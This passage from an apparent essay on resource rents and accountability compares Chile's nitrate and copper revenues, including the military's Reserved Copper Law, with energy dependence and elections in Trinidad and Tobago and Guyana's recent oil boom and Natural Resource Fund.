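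Nitrate duties supplied about half of Chile's ordinary revenue from around 1890 until the First World War, and import duties supplied much of the rest. Chileans paid the import duties through the prices of the goods they bought, though nitrate exports earned a good part of the foreign currency that paid for the imports, as gold did in Portugal. Norway was also rich in natural resources at the time, but Peres Cajías and colleagues found, in the version of their study published in 2022, that its government depended little on revenue from them.

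### A Congress that controlled the nitrate money

Silver helped the Spanish crown govern without the Cortes, but in Chile the legislature won control of the windfall, though only after a civil war. President José Manuel Balmaceda wanted to spend the nitrate money on large public works, and Congress refused to approve his budget. When he went ahead without its consent in January 1891, the navy sided with Congress and captured the nitrate provinces. The export duties then paid for the army that defeated him. For the next 33 years Congress often brought down cabinets.

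Historians disagree about how much nitrate had to do with the war. *La caída de Balmaceda y las finanzas públicas en Chile* (Bowman and Wallerstein 1982) summarises a 1972 argument by Vergara and Barros that before the windfall the state did little beyond keeping order, so wealthy families could tolerate a powerful president. Once the state had a fortune to spend, its decisions could help or ruin them, and they wanted to make those decisions themselves. Harold Blakemore put more weight on politics, blaming presidents' habit of interfering in elections and Balmaceda's arrogance. He also found that nitrate policy hardly changed after the war. Both accounts could be partly right, since the fight over who controlled the budget was older than nitrate but mattered more when the budget doubled.

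Congress answered to few Chileans. Only literate men could vote, and only about a third of the population could read in the 1890s. Parties bought votes, and landowners told their tenants how to vote. In the presidential election of 1920, fewer than 5% of Chileans voted.

This narrow electorate probably explains why Chile dropped its taxes while Norway kept them. Most Norwegian voters stood to gain more from public services than from tax cuts, while in Chile the rich people who would gain most from tax cuts controlled Congress. *The nitrate shock and the deepening of the rent seeking* similarly concludes that the windfall made Chile's elite behave more like people who live on rents.

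The nitrate era contradicts the simplest revenue version of the claim, because the government collected almost nothing directly from its citizens but still had to answer to an elected legislature. Most Chileans, however, had no say to lose, and the right to vote in national elections did not widen again until women gained it in 1949. Congress had brought back taxes on property, inheritance and income several decades earlier. That gap makes it hard to credit the taxes with the wider vote, particularly as women were also gaining the vote in many countries with other tax systems.

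An income tax, which became law in January 1924, did not keep the old Congress in power either. That September, army officers forced through a package of laws and ended parliamentary rule, and the constitution of 1925 gave presidents back much of their power.

### Copper in a taxed economy

Copper has never paid for as much of Chile's government as nitrate did. In the 1950s and 1960s, when American firms owned the mines and copper made up less than a tenth of GDP, taxes on the large copper companies supplied very roughly a tenth to a quarter of government revenue, depending on the copper price. Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines in 1971, and the military government later placed them under a state company, Codelco. After 1990 private companies opened large new mines, so the state now receives copper money both from owning Codelco and from taxing private companies.

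Copper's share of revenue peaked at about a third in 2006 and 2007, when copper mining was about a fifth of GDP. Since 2013 copper has usually made up a tenth or less of both revenue and GDP, though its share was higher in 2021, when prices jumped. VAT now brings in more than a third of central government revenue and income tax about another third, though mining companies pay some of the income tax. Chile therefore relies more on taxes than Norway does in most years.

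Judged by spending, Chile looks even less like a rentier state in the peak years. Revenue in 2006 was about 26% of GDP, and copper supplied a third of it, or 8 to 9% of GDP. The government ran a surplus of 7 to 8% of GDP, so it saved most of the copper money, and its other income covered more than nine tenths of its spending. Since 2001 Chile has based its spending on a panel of outside experts' estimate of the long-run copper price, and much of the surplus went into sovereign wealth funds.

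Chileans paid attention to copper revenue even though it did not come from their taxes. In 2006 hundreds of thousands of secondary school students protested, with a slogan that contrasted the soaring price of copper with the state of their schools. Like the Norwegian argument about the oil fund, this is evidence that people watch resource revenue as well as taxes, at least when the resource's price is in the news every day.

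Taxing mines is still easier than taxing Chileans. In March 2023 the lower house rejected a tax reform that would have raised direct taxes to pay for pensions and health care, but a new royalty on mine operators became law that August. Nazer Ahumada and Llorca-Jaña compare the arguments against the tax reform with those of the 1880s.

### The coup of 1973

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and closed Congress. General Augusto Pinochet ruled until March 1990. By 1973 Chile had held competitive elections for four decades, had given illiterate people the vote, and collected at least three quarters of its revenue from sources other than copper. A large taxed economy could still make coups less likely, but it did not prevent this one, and anyone who credits taxation for Chile's accountability since 1990 has to explain why.

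A defender of the claim could reply that Allende's government no longer depended on taxes. By 1973 its deficit was more than a fifth of GDP, and the central bank printed money to cover it. Prices rose by several hundred percent that year, so taxes lost much of their value before the Treasury received them. Taxes still made up most of revenue but paid for much less of spending. Like resource rent, printed money let the government spend more than it collected in taxes.

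The point about the budget is fair, but it does not explain the coup. Congress still constrained Allende. Opposition parties held a majority there and obstructed his programme, and in August 1973 the lower house accused him of breaking the constitution. The officers who destroyed accountability could do so because they had the weapons, and they did not need printed money or copper.

The income version of the claim also fits Chile poorly. In October 1972 truck owners, shopkeepers and professional associations stopped work to protest against the government. Many of them had livelihoods that the government did not control, which is the source of independence this version relies on, yet some later welcomed the coup. Dunning's argument fits better. Allende's government was taking over estates and factories, and property owners feared that an elected majority would take more. When copper prices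 fell after 1970, the state also had less money to pay for its programme in other ways. So private wealth financed resistance to a democracy, as Dunning expects in a very unequal country.

The dictatorship then taxed Chileans without consulting them, introducing a 20% VAT in 1975 when no parliament was sitting. VAT needs less cooperation than an income tax because firms deduct the tax paid on their purchases from the tax due on their sales. A shop therefore wants an invoice from its supplier, and the invoice shows tax officials what the supplier sold. In tax bargaining theory, a tax that is partly self-enforcing lets a ruler concede less in return for revenue. Pinochet's government still faced opposition, and in 1983 the copper workers' confederation called the first national day of protest. The government needed the miners' labor but did not give way at once. It dismissed many of them and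 jailed the confederation's leader. It lost power through a vote in 1988, when 56% of voters refused Pinochet another eight years under a constitution his government had written.

### The armed forces' own copper money

The armed forces were one Chilean institution that did escape parliamentary control by drawing on resource rent. Carrasco Astudillo (2025), in *La paralización del mecanismo de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas*, traces special military funding back to 1938, when the armed forces received 90% of the income from leases of public land in the far south. In 1958, after a clash with Argentina over Snipe islet, Congress passed Law 13.196, known as the Reserved Copper Law, to pay for weapons. "Reserved" meant secret, and the text appeared only in a restricted edition of the official gazette.

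The levy changed several times, and the largest changes came under military rule.

| Period | Levy | Guaranteed minimum per year | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1958 | 15% of the large copper companies' profits | None reported | Armed forces |
| From the mid-1970s | 10% of Codelco's copper sales abroad | $90 million | Armed forces |
| From the late 1980s to 2019 | 10% of all Codelco's sales abroad, including by-products | $180 million, rising with US prices | Armed forces |
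| 2020 to 2028 | 10% of Codelco's sales abroad | None | Treasury |
| 2029 to 2031 | 7.5%, then 5%, then 2.5% | None | Treasury |

Carrasco attributes the wider base and the higher minimum to a 1987 law. The notes to the declassified text in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 20.977* (2016) date both changes to a 1985 law, which took effect in stages.

The move from profits to sales mattered more than the lower rate suggests, because the armed forces' income no longer depended on whether the mines made money. Suppose Codelco sells copper worth 100 and spends 60 producing it. A 15% tax on profits takes 6, while a 10% levy on sales takes 10. If the price then falls by a quarter and costs stay the same, profits drop from 40 to 15. The profits tax now takes 2.25, while the sales levy takes 7.5, half of the profit.

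The guaranteed minimum protected the military from low sales too. If 10% of copper sales came to $120 million in a year when the minimum was $180 million, the Treasury had to pay the other $60 million from a line in the annual budget that had no upper limit. Taxpayers therefore helped pay for weapons when copper revenue fell short, and Congress did not decide the amount in any year.

The money also bypassed the rest of the budget. The central bank paid the levy in dollars to the Treasury, which divided it equally among reserve accounts for the army, the navy and the air force. Each service bought weapons under secret decrees. The comptroller general, Chile's chief auditor, did not check the decrees for legality beforehand and could audit the spending only in secret. The receipts stayed out of the national accounts, and loans that the services repaid from them did not count against the state's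 borrowing limit. A defence council of ministers and commanders authorised the withdrawals. It also had a small fund of its own, which it could spend only if all three commanders-in-chief agreed.

Elected governments had some control over military purchases after 1990, because the finance and defence ministers had to approve them by decree. But a president could not freely dismiss the commanders until the constitution changed in 2005. The military's share grew far beyond the minimum, to almost $1 billion a year when copper prices were high. In 2015 journalists revealed that army staff had used false invoices to steal from the fund, and that a corporal had gambled away a large amount of the money in a casino. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2016 to make the text of Law 13.196 public.

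This is better evidence for the revenue version than anything in Chile's national totals. Even $1 billion was only a few percent of government revenue at the height of the boom, so it barely affected the country's measured reliance on taxes. Yet under the same constitution, ministries that needed money from Congress every year had to explain their plans to it, while the armed forces did not have to explain their weapons purchases. The comparison suggests that citizens' control over an institution depends on how that institution gets its money, even when taxes pay for nearly everything else.

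But the comparison does not isolate the effect of rent. The armed forces had just governed the country for 16 years, and they secured other privileges unrelated to copper, including a law passed as the dictatorship ended that guaranteed their ordinary, tax-funded budget would not fall below its 1989 level in real terms. Since they could win that protection for tax money, they might have won secrecy for their weapons budget without copper. Copper made the privilege easier to grant, because taxpayers had to contribute only when sales were low.

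Congress ended the military's reserved share of copper revenue in 2019, when it passed Law 21.174. The government had proposed repeal in 2011, according to Temas Públicos, the bulletin of a Chilean think tank. The armed forces now plan their equipment over several years and receive money from two funds, one for planned purchases and one for emergencies such as war. The bill's sponsors argued that military funding should not depend on the price of copper and that elected legislators should debate defence spending in public. Codelco now pays the levy to the Treasury and will do so until the levy ends in 2032.

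Congress soon used its new control, postponing payments into both funds in the 2024 budget and into the emergency fund in the 2025 budget. Carrasco objects in a law journal that a one-year budget cannot lawfully override a permanent law, and that the delays weaken the country's defences. Steady funding for equipment that takes years to buy is a reasonable aim, and Congress could withhold money unwisely. President Eduardo Frei Montalva had earlier held back about $69 million of the copper money between 1965 and 1970. In 1969 General Roberto Viaux responded by occupying a regiment's barracks in Santiago to demand better funding for the army.

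## Trinidad and Tobago: sixty years of elections on oil and gas

Trinidad and Tobago, a two-island country off Venezuela, became independent from Britain in 1962 and has never missed a general election. At its peaks, energy has supplied more than half of government revenue, about twice oil's share in Norway today but a smaller share than Botswana received from diamonds and its central bank in the 1980s and 1990s.

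### Energy's share since independence

Trinidad had an oil industry before it had an elected government. Shell began producing there in 1913, and by 1960 oil dominated exports. Sugar still provided a fifth of employment but only 12% of exports, according to *Natural Resources and Small Island Economies*. In *Trinidad and Tobago* (1988), Auty puts petroleum at a fifth of state revenue in the early 1970s. New offshore fields then started producing just as the world oil price quadrupled, and the government took five-sixths of the extra income.

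That boom ended in the early 1980s. A second one followed the start of liquefied natural gas exports in 1999, and *The Social and Economic Impact of the Practice of Industrial Policy* gives figures for 2007, near the second boom's peak. The later rows of the table come from the Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago's *Key Economic Indicators T&T Energy Sector* (2025); *Trinidad and Tobago Selected Issues*, an IMF paper by Chaverri Morales, Nagle and Matz (2026); and Walker's report on the October 2026 budget, *Trinidad and Tobago unveils TT$63.4B 2027 budget*.

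| Period | Share of GDP | Share of state revenue | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 20% | 20% | Almost 75% |
| 1974–78 | – | 60% | – |
| 2007 | 43% | 56% | – |
| 2023–24 | 23% | 28% | 80% |
| 2025 | Almost 20% | About 35% | About 80% of goods |
| 2026/27 budget | – | 24% | – |

Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Tancoo’s tightrope bets on growth* (2025) put energy at 20% of revenue in the 2025/26 budget, while the IMF put it at 35% for 2025. One year's change is unlikely to explain that gap. The IMF probably counts more kinds of income, such as dividends from the state gas company. Both figures are much lower than the average of 49% given in *Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Price Fluctuations in a Small Oil Exporting Economy* (Jagessar and Conrad, 2023). Gas output has fallen by 45%, according to the finance minister.

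### A mutiny, a coup attempt and seven changes of government

The People's National Movement (PNM) won power in 1956 under the historian Eric Williams and kept it for thirty years. The most serious challenge in that time came in 1970, when young black Trinidadians marched against unemployment and foreign ownership, and part of the army mutinied. The government declared a state of emergency and survived. The main opposition boycotted the 1971 election, so the PNM won every seat on a turnout of about a third.

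The PNM then changed its policies anyway. It bought up foreign companies, promised to spread income more evenly and, once the oil money came, subsidised food, fuel and jobs. Auty thinks the subsidies were larger than in the other oil exporters he studied because the country was a democracy and its government had been vulnerable to organised protest since 1970. If he is right, Trinidadians held their government to account by marching and striking.

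The PNM finally lost in 1986, the year the oil price collapsed, when a coalition took 33 of the 36 seats. Four years later an armed group, the Jamaat al Muslimeen, stormed parliament and the state television station and held the prime minister, Arthur Robinson, hostage for six days. About two dozen people died. This time the army stayed loyal, and the rebels surrendered in return for an amnesty. The courts later freed them because of it. Voters removed Robinson's government at the next election, in 1991.

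Power changed hands again in 1995, 2001, 2010, 2015 and 2025, usually between the PNM and the United National Congress (UNC) or a coalition it led. The most difficult transfer was in 2001, when the two parties won 18 seats each and the president appointed a PNM government. Parliament could not elect a Speaker, so it could not pass a new budget, and the country voted again in October 2002, a week into the next financial year. Even with oil and gas money, the cabinet could not govern for long without parliament, because it needed parliament's approval to spend that money.

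### Three explanations

Several safeguards predate the large oil and gas rents, though not oil production itself. Oilfield strikes in 1937 grew into an island-wide revolt, and the unions that came out of it helped press for wider voting rights. All adults could vote from 1946. By the early 1970s about 70% of workers belonged to a union, a level that only a few small European countries exceeded. The final court of appeal is still the Privy Council in London, and Trinidad and Tobago's government does not appoint its judges.

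Mauritius gives some support to this explanation. In the early 1960s, like Trinidad and Tobago, it was a British sugar colony with a parliament, an ethnically mixed population and 800,000 to 900,000 people, but it had no oil. Both countries have remained democracies. If reliance on rent had been decisive, they should have diverged politically, as they did economically. Two countries cannot settle the matter, but comparing them holds colonial institutions roughly constant, which comparing Norway with Nigeria does not.

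The second explanation is ethnic balance. In 1970 the population was 43% black and 40% Indian, and the parties drew their support largely along ethnic lines. Neither side could rely on a permanent majority, and the loser always kept enough loyal voters to compete again. But the same balance existed during the PNM's thirty years in office, so it cannot be the whole explanation; the opposition had to unite as well, as it did in 1986. Ethnic competition also forces each party to offer something to the smaller groups that could tip an election. *Natural Resources and Small Island Economies* blames these groups' demands for the failure of three successive governments to balance the budget after 1986.

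The PNM's dominance may even have helped the country to save. Trinidad and Tobago put 70% of the 1974–78 windfall abroad, far more than the other oil exporters Auty studied, and he gives the lack of effective opposition as one reason. Mehlum and colleagues argued that in Norway, by contrast, frequent changes of government gave politicians a reason to agree on rules. Trinidad and Tobago had no such rules in the 1970s, and its saving fell to slightly less than half of the second windfall, in 1979–81.

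A third explanation is that the government also taxed the rest of the economy. Energy employs only about 2% of workers, and taxes on other sectors have always supplied a substantial part of revenue. This explanation comes closest to the claim about Norway, Botswana and Chile, but its strength depends on where the other sectors get their money.

### How much of the economy ran on energy money

In October 2026, the finance minister, Davendranath Tancoo, told parliament that energy income "facilitates the operations and development of our non-energy sectors," according to CBC Barbados' *Trinidadian government plans to reopen oil refinery*. He also defended plans to restart the state refinery, which closed in 2018, as a lifeline for contractors, roti shops and sellers of doubles, a street food. Much of these businesses' custom came from oil workers' wages, so part of their income came indirectly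 from oil rent.

The slump of the 1980s gives a rough measure of how much the non-oil economy depended on oil. Oil revenue fell after 1981, and the government first covered the gap from its savings, then cut spending on investment and subsidies. Auty reports that the non-oil economy shrank by about 22% between 1982 and 1985. That probably understates its dependence, because the government was still drawing down its foreign reserves, which fell from $3.4 billion at the end of 1981 to little more than $1 billion four years later. On the other hand, some of the decline may have come from an overvalued currency, which hurt non-oil exporters.

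A second measure comes from the IMF paper, which calculates the non-energy primary deficit. This is the amount by which government spending, leaving out interest, exceeds the revenue collected outside the energy sector. Chaverri Morales and colleagues projected it at 13.3% of non-energy GDP in 2027. In the earlier example of recycled rent, each unit of oil money that the state spent at home supported 2.5 units of income. On the same assumptions,

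share of the non-energy economy that depends on energy money = 2.5 × 13.3% ≈ 33%.

If a third of the economy outside oil and gas depends on energy money, so does a third of the tax it pays. In the 2026/27 budget, TT$45.1 billion of the projected TT$59.7 billion in revenue, or 75%, comes from outside oil and gas. Subtracting the third that depends on energy money would leave about 50% of total revenue.

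The estimate is rough. It is too high if people would have found other work without the energy money, or if part of the deficit is borrowed, as it is now. It also leaves out what energy companies and their employees spend locally, which makes it too low. Even so, it suggests that the government does need its taxpayers, though less than its accounts imply. The need was probably weaker in the 1970s. Private employment fell between 1975 and 1978, and the dollar value of non-oil exports dropped by 30% over the first boom. The growth came from construction, services and public jobs, which did not have to compete with foreign producers.

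### Booms and lean years

| | 1974–81, boom | 1982–93, slump | 2004–08, boom | Since 2009, mostly lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes outside energy | Kept, then cut | VAT introduced | Cut | New levies from 2025 |
| Public spending | Payroll and subsidies grew | Late cuts | Grew with the oil price | Stayed high |
| Governing party | Won in 1976 and 1981 | Lost in 1986 and 1991 | Won in 2007 | Lost in 2010, 2015 and 2025; won in 2020 |

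Taxes have mostly fallen when energy revenue rose and risen when it fell, as the revenue version of the claim predicts. The first boom was a partial exception, because the government kept its progressive non-oil taxes to limit its dependence on oil and only adjusted the brackets for inflation. It cut income tax during the second windfall, and tax cuts used about an eighth of the windfall of 2004–08. In 2025, when energy revenue was short, Tancoo doubled the duties on alcohol and cigars and introduced new charges on banks and landlords. His next budget proposed VAT on foreign digital services and a limit on the past losses that companies can deduct from taxable profits, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Trinité-et-Tobago présente un budget de 63,3 milliards de dollars TT*.

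A bargain is much harder to find in these changes. The government that introduced VAT in 1990 won only two seats in the following year's election, but it had also presided over a deep recession and cut public pay. Voters punished it but gained no new control over the budget. Two of the country's main restraints on public money do not follow the revenue pattern either. Parliament passed the law governing the Heritage and Stabilisation Fund in 2007, at the height of a boom. It passed a law creating an independent regulator of public contracts in 2015, when oil prices were falling, but that law did not take full effect until 2023.

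Patronage grew in the booms and then proved hard to withdraw. Between 1974 and 1978 public employment rose from 86,000 to 158,000, or from less than a quarter of all workers to more than a third. A special works programme employed 50,000 people in 1980, about 10,000 at a time, typically for two hours a day. In *Estimating the Effects of Energy Price Shocks for Trinidad and Tobago*, Satnarine-Singh and Gauto (2026) used a statistical model to estimate how a rise of about 49% in the oil price affected government revenue and spending between 1970 and 1992. Revenue was 16% higher after one year, and the effect faded after three. Spending was 13% higher in the third year and still 11% higher in the fifth. The effects since 1993 have been smaller, but the rise in spending has still outlasted the rise in revenue.

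Electoral competition helps to explain why. The UNC took office in 2025 having promised civil servants a 10% pay rise. By October 2026 all 40,000 workers covered by the main public service union's negotiations were on higher salaries, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *TRINIDAD-Government allocates funding for payment to public sector workers*. That year's deficit was about TT$7 billion, against a planned TT$3.9 billion. The same government cut two make-work schemes, CEPEP and URP, and set aside money for replacements. Workers on such schemes can lose their pay when the government changes, and supporters of the income version worry about this kind of dependence.

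That dependence has not silenced people. The state took over the largest sugar company in the 1970s, so many of the opposition's supporters became state employees. Their union leader, Basdeo Panday, later founded an opposition party and became prime minister in 1995. A PNM government closed the company in 2003, eliminating roughly 9,000 jobs. The company had lost money for decades, so the closure may not have been political, but a government that owns its opponents' workplace can close it for political reasons and justify the decision on other grounds.

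Corruption follows the oil price less closely. *Natural Resources and Small Island Economies* reports that control of corruption deteriorated around the 2004–08 boom, when rising incomes would normally have improved it. An inquiry into the state construction company UDeCOTT embarrassed the PNM just before it lost the 2010 election. But one of the country's best-known scandals, over contracts for a new terminal at Piarco airport, began in the late 1990s, when oil was cheap. Scandals also come to light years after the deals, often because a rival party has taken office, so the dates when they emerge are weak evidence of when officials were most corrupt.

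Elections show a clearer pattern. The governing party won all three elections in the boom years, and five of the seven changes of government came in a slump or after energy income had fallen. But voters in most democracies punish governments for recessions, and the opposition was divided in all three boom-time elections. Energy money may well have protected incumbents, but those who lost still left office.

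### How far the case reaches

Trinidad and Tobago is a weaker test of the revenue version than Botswana. Even in 1974–78, about 40% of revenue came from outside oil. In the simple model of a ruler's choice, a ruler with 60 in rent would still give taxpayers a say in return for 40 in taxes. But if half of those taxes were recycled rent, he would refuse because the real gain would be too small. The 1970s accounts are not good enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

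Trinidad and Tobago's existing democracy survived about eight years of very high rents, and the country later changed governments peacefully while energy still paid for a quarter to a half of the state. We cannot infer from this what several decades of near-total dependence would do, because the rents rose and fell too quickly. People also knew by 1974 that the new oilfields were limited, so no government could plan to do without taxpayers permanently. The Heritage and Stabilisation Fund is too small to change this. It holds about 24% of GDP, or roughly one year of non-energy revenue, whereas Norway's fund holds about 13 years of mainland taxes.

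The government also still needed its citizens as workers. They ran the refineries, cut the cane, staffed the ministries and served in the army, part of which mutinied in 1970. A government with steadier rents and a mostly foreign workforce would have much less to fear from a strike. Neighbouring Guyana, where oil has outgrown the rest of the economy within a few years, is a closer test of the effects of larger rents.

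## Guyana: a democracy whose economy turned to oil within a few years

Guyana began pumping oil in December 2019, and by 2024 oil made up about 65% of its GDP, compared with 43% for energy in Trinidad and Tobago near the peak of its second boom. Guyana has about a million people, and before the oil it already held contested elections and funded its government mainly through taxes. If accountability depends on governments needing tax revenue, it should now begin to weaken in Guyana. It is too early to tell, because statistical studies suggest that oil usually takes longer than this to change a regime, but the government publishes enough figures to follow the case as it develops.

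### Oil and the rest of the economy

The 65% can be worked out from IMF (2025), which put the 2024 budget deficit at 7.3% of GDP and 21% of non-oil GDP, so the non-oil economy must have been about 35% of the total. Real GDP in 2025 was about 6.5 times its 2019 level, according to figures in the finance minister's *Budget Speech 2026* (Singh, 2026). The non-oil economy grew by 58% over the same six years. In the first half of 2026 the whole economy grew by 33.3% and the non-oil part by 10.1%, according to CBC Barbados' *Guyana’s petroleum revenue projected at more than six billion US dollars* (2026).

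Guyana's non-oil growth depends heavily on oil money. IMF staff named construction as the main driver of that growth in July 2026, according to Pravda.Ru's *Guyana's real economy expands by 33.3 per cent in first half* (2026). Construction has more than tripled since 2019, and in 2025 the government spent 685 billion Guyanese dollars (about US$3.3 billion) on public investment, more than the 435 billion it collected in taxes.

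Guyana's non-oil economy grew by about 3% a year between 2012 and 2019. Had it kept that pace, it would have been about a quarter smaller in 2025 than it was, which gives a rough idea of how much of it comes from recycled oil rent. The formula applied to Trinidad and Tobago puts Guyana's share at over 90%, which can't be right because most of the non-oil economy existed before the oil. The formula also assumes that oil money is spent on local wages, but Guyana spends much of it on imported materials and machinery.

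Jobs outside oil are plentiful. Gold mining alone provided more than 20,000 in 2025, and the government's Mid-Year Report found that demand for workers exceeded supply, according to HGPTV's *Food Prices Up 6.7%* (2026). The government wants to fill the gap with foreigners and Guyanese living abroad. Net migration in 2025 was about 70 people per thousand residents, up from 7 in 2021. If the labor version of the claim is right, bringing in these workers weakens citizens' influence over the government.

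### What the state receives

A consortium led by ExxonMobil produces the oil under a 2016 contract. The companies may take up to 75% of output to recover their costs, and they split the rest equally with the state, which also gets a 2% royalty. At first, this gave the state about 14.5% of the oil. Martinez (2026) reports in *Guyana Banked $2bn of Oil Money in Six Months* that the state received nearly US$2 billion in the first half of 2026 from a field that made US$12 billion. The Mid-Year Report later put crude exports for those months at US$15 billion.

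The state's share is now rising quickly because the companies have recovered much of what they spent. In January the government expected to receive 40 of the year's 309 tanker loads as profit oil, and by the Mid-Year Report it expected 84 of 326. With higher prices as well, its forecast of oil income for 2026 more than doubled to US$6.5 billion, a level the January budget had not expected before 2028.

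The table uses the budget's figures, except that oil income for 2026 is the later forecast, converted at the budget's exchange rate.

| Billion Guyanese dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 420 | 435 | 486 |
| Withdrawals from the oil fund | 330 | 512 | 495 |
| Other revenue | 35 | 46 | 85 |
| Tax reliance, counting withdrawals | 54% | 44% | 46% |
| Oil income paid into the fund | 536 | 515 | 1,355 |
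| Tax reliance, counting all oil income | 42% | 44% | 25% |

The 2026 budget still looks almost evenly divided between taxes and oil, but the state is earning nearly three times as much from oil as from taxes. In the model of a ruler's choice, with the same illustrative cost of sharing power, the ruler wants the taxpayers' cooperation only while taxes exceed half of the rent. Guyana's taxes were 84% of its oil income in 2025 and would be 36% in 2026. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but this ratio has not changed as much in a single year in any other country described so far.

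### The Natural Resource Fund

All the state's oil income goes into a sovereign wealth fund, the Natural Resource Fund, and reaches the budget only through withdrawals that the National Assembly approves. The Parliament of Guyana's *Natural Resource Fund Act 2019* tied withdrawals to what a technical committee considered sustainable. In 2021 the present government, which took office in 2020, replaced that law with one that sets withdrawals by a fixed formula based on the previous year's deposits. The new law also created a board that the president appoints and cut a public oversight committee from 22 members to nine.

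The government presents the 2021 law as a gain for accountability. *Withdrawal from the Natural Resource Fund* (Guyana High Commission in South Africa, 2024) cites the requirement that parliament approve withdrawals every year. The government has also published its oil receipts in the Official Gazette since April 2022. These are real safeguards, and the copper money that went to Chile's armed forces had nothing like them. But a government with a parliamentary majority can approve its own withdrawals and change the formula.

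Guyana changed the formula for withdrawals from its Natural Resource Fund in 2024, while parliament was debating that year's budget. The 2021 formula allowed the government to withdraw all of the first US$500 million deposited the year before, then 75%, 50%, 25% and 5% of the next four blocks of US$500 million, and 3% of anything above that. The 2024 formula allows it to withdraw all of the first US$1 billion, according to Guyana Times' *Bill tabled to increase oil money drawdown from NRF* (2024). The ceilings in the budget tables fit shares of 95%, 90%, 85% and 50% for the next four blocks of US$1 billion, and 10% for anything above US$5 billion.

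| Year of withdrawal | Deposits the year before | Ceiling, 2021 formula | Ceiling, 2024 formula | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,254 | 1,002 | – | 1,002 |
| 2024 | 1,617 | 1,154 | 1,586 | 1,586 |
| 2025 | 2,571 | 1,277 | 2,464 | 2,463 |
| 2026 | 2,471 | 1,274 | 2,374 | 2,374 (planned) |
| 2027 | 6,498 (forecast) | 1,395 | 4,350 | – |

The figures are in millions of US dollars, and some are calculated from the formulas. The government has taken almost exactly the maximum every year. The World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook* (2026) assumes this will continue. If it does, and other revenue stays near its 2026 level, taxes will supply about a third of the budget in 2027.

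*It is clear the NRF will continue to underperform*, a letter in Stabroek News, complained that the new rule would leave only about US$100 million of a year's deposits in the fund and that it had passed without substantial support from both sides. That figure was right for the 2026 budget, but oil income has since jumped. Because the ceiling depends on the previous year's deposits, Guyana should save about US$4 billion in 2026. The minister defended the higher ceiling as a way to speed up public services, according to Guyana Chronicle's *Amended NRF withdrawal rule, revised debt ceilings before the House for approval* (2024).

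The government has also been borrowing while it saves. In June 2026 its public debt was US$8.6 billion, twice the US$4.3 billion in the fund. Even without subtracting the debt, the fund could replace less than two years of taxes, far less than Norway's fund could. Guyana's rulers therefore still need taxpayers, as long as oil income stays near its 2025 level.

### Fewer income taxpayers and more cash grants

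In 2020 people in Guyana paid income tax on monthly earnings above 65,000 Guyanese dollars, slightly less than the public sector minimum wage. The government had doubled that threshold by 2025, which took 60,000 people out of income tax, according to Caribbean Today's *Trillion Dollar Budget Presented to Guyana's Parliament*. In 2026 it raised the threshold to 140,000, well above the minimum wage, and NCN Guyana reported that this would take another 5,000 people out of income tax. The government also cut income tax rates in 2025, and the 2026 budget abolished the net property tax on individuals and company tax on farming. Since March 2022 drivers have paid no excise tax on fuel, which costs the state an estimated 100 billion a year.

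The state now pays many citizens more than it takes from them in income tax. Every adult is due a grant of 100,000 Guyanese dollars (about US$480) in 2026, at a total cost of about 60 billion, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Guyana tables historic $1.558 trillion budget with cash grants and tax relief*. Adults had received a similar grant before, and President Irfaan Ali promised more over the next five years, as reported in *$100k cash grant for Guyanese 18 years and older in Budget 2026* by Guyana's Department of Public Information. Parents get 85,000 per schoolchild, and the old-age pension has risen from 20,500 a month in 2020 to 46,000. Together with public assistance for the poor, these payments come to about 145 billion in 2026. Personal income tax and withholding tax raised only about 119 billion in 2025, almost a quarter less than the year before.

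A state stops depending on its taxpayers through these steps, but Guyana has not gone far with them. Total tax revenue still rose in 2025, because company tax grew by 24%, customs and trade taxes by 27%, and VAT and excise by 15.5%. In 2024 taxes were about 23% of non-oil GDP but only 8% of total GDP. The government has shifted the tax burden from wages to companies and shop prices, where most voters may notice it less. Pensions and some school grants existed before the oil, so the boom explains only their growth.

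Private business has become more dependent on ministers as well. The Local Content Act of 2021 reserves some oil industry contracts for Guyanese firms that hold a government certificate. More than 1,200 firms had registered by January 2026. Their customers are mostly private oil companies and contractors, but a minister who controls the certificates could make an opponent's business fail. None of the election observers' findings cited below describes this happening.

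### Elections since the first oil

Guyana voted on 2 March 2020, ten weeks after oil production began. An election official in the largest district, which includes the capital, Georgetown, announced results that would have kept President David Granger's coalition in power, but they did not match the tally sheets from polling stations. The dispute lasted five months, through court cases and a recount observed by the Caribbean Community, a regional bloc. The recount showed that the opposition People's Progressive Party/Civic (PPP/C) had won by about 15,000 votes, and Ali became president in August.

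Oil revenue cannot have paid for the attempt to change the election result, because the state had hardly received any. The expected money may still have made holding office more valuable, as Robinson, Torvik and Verdier's model of a resource boom implies. Granger's coalition also had an unfair advantage before the oil money arrived. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2020) found that the coalition was clearly misusing state resources and that state media openly favoured it.

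Five years later, with oil paying for half of the budget, the PPP/C won 36 of the 65 seats and Ali took 55% of the vote. The Commonwealth's *Guyana elections seen as fair, but inclusivity challenges remain* (2025) reports that observers considered voting and counting professional but criticised media bias towards the governing party and weak rules on campaign money. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* again found misuse of state resources, and recorded allegations of pressure on civil servants. Guyana's Department of Public Information's *EU report praises transparency in Guyana’s GRE* stressed improvements in how officials ran the vote. The two EU reports describe much the same abuse under rival parties, so the 2025 findings are weak evidence that oil made elections less fair, although the governing party had more money at its disposal by then.

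The biggest surprise was We Invest in Nationhood (WIN), which the gold trader Azruddin Mohamed had founded a few months earlier. It won 16 seats and replaced the traditional opposition as the second-largest party. The US Treasury had sanctioned Mohamed in 2024, and prosecutors in Florida later charged him and his father with smuggling gold and laundering money. Both deny wrongdoing.

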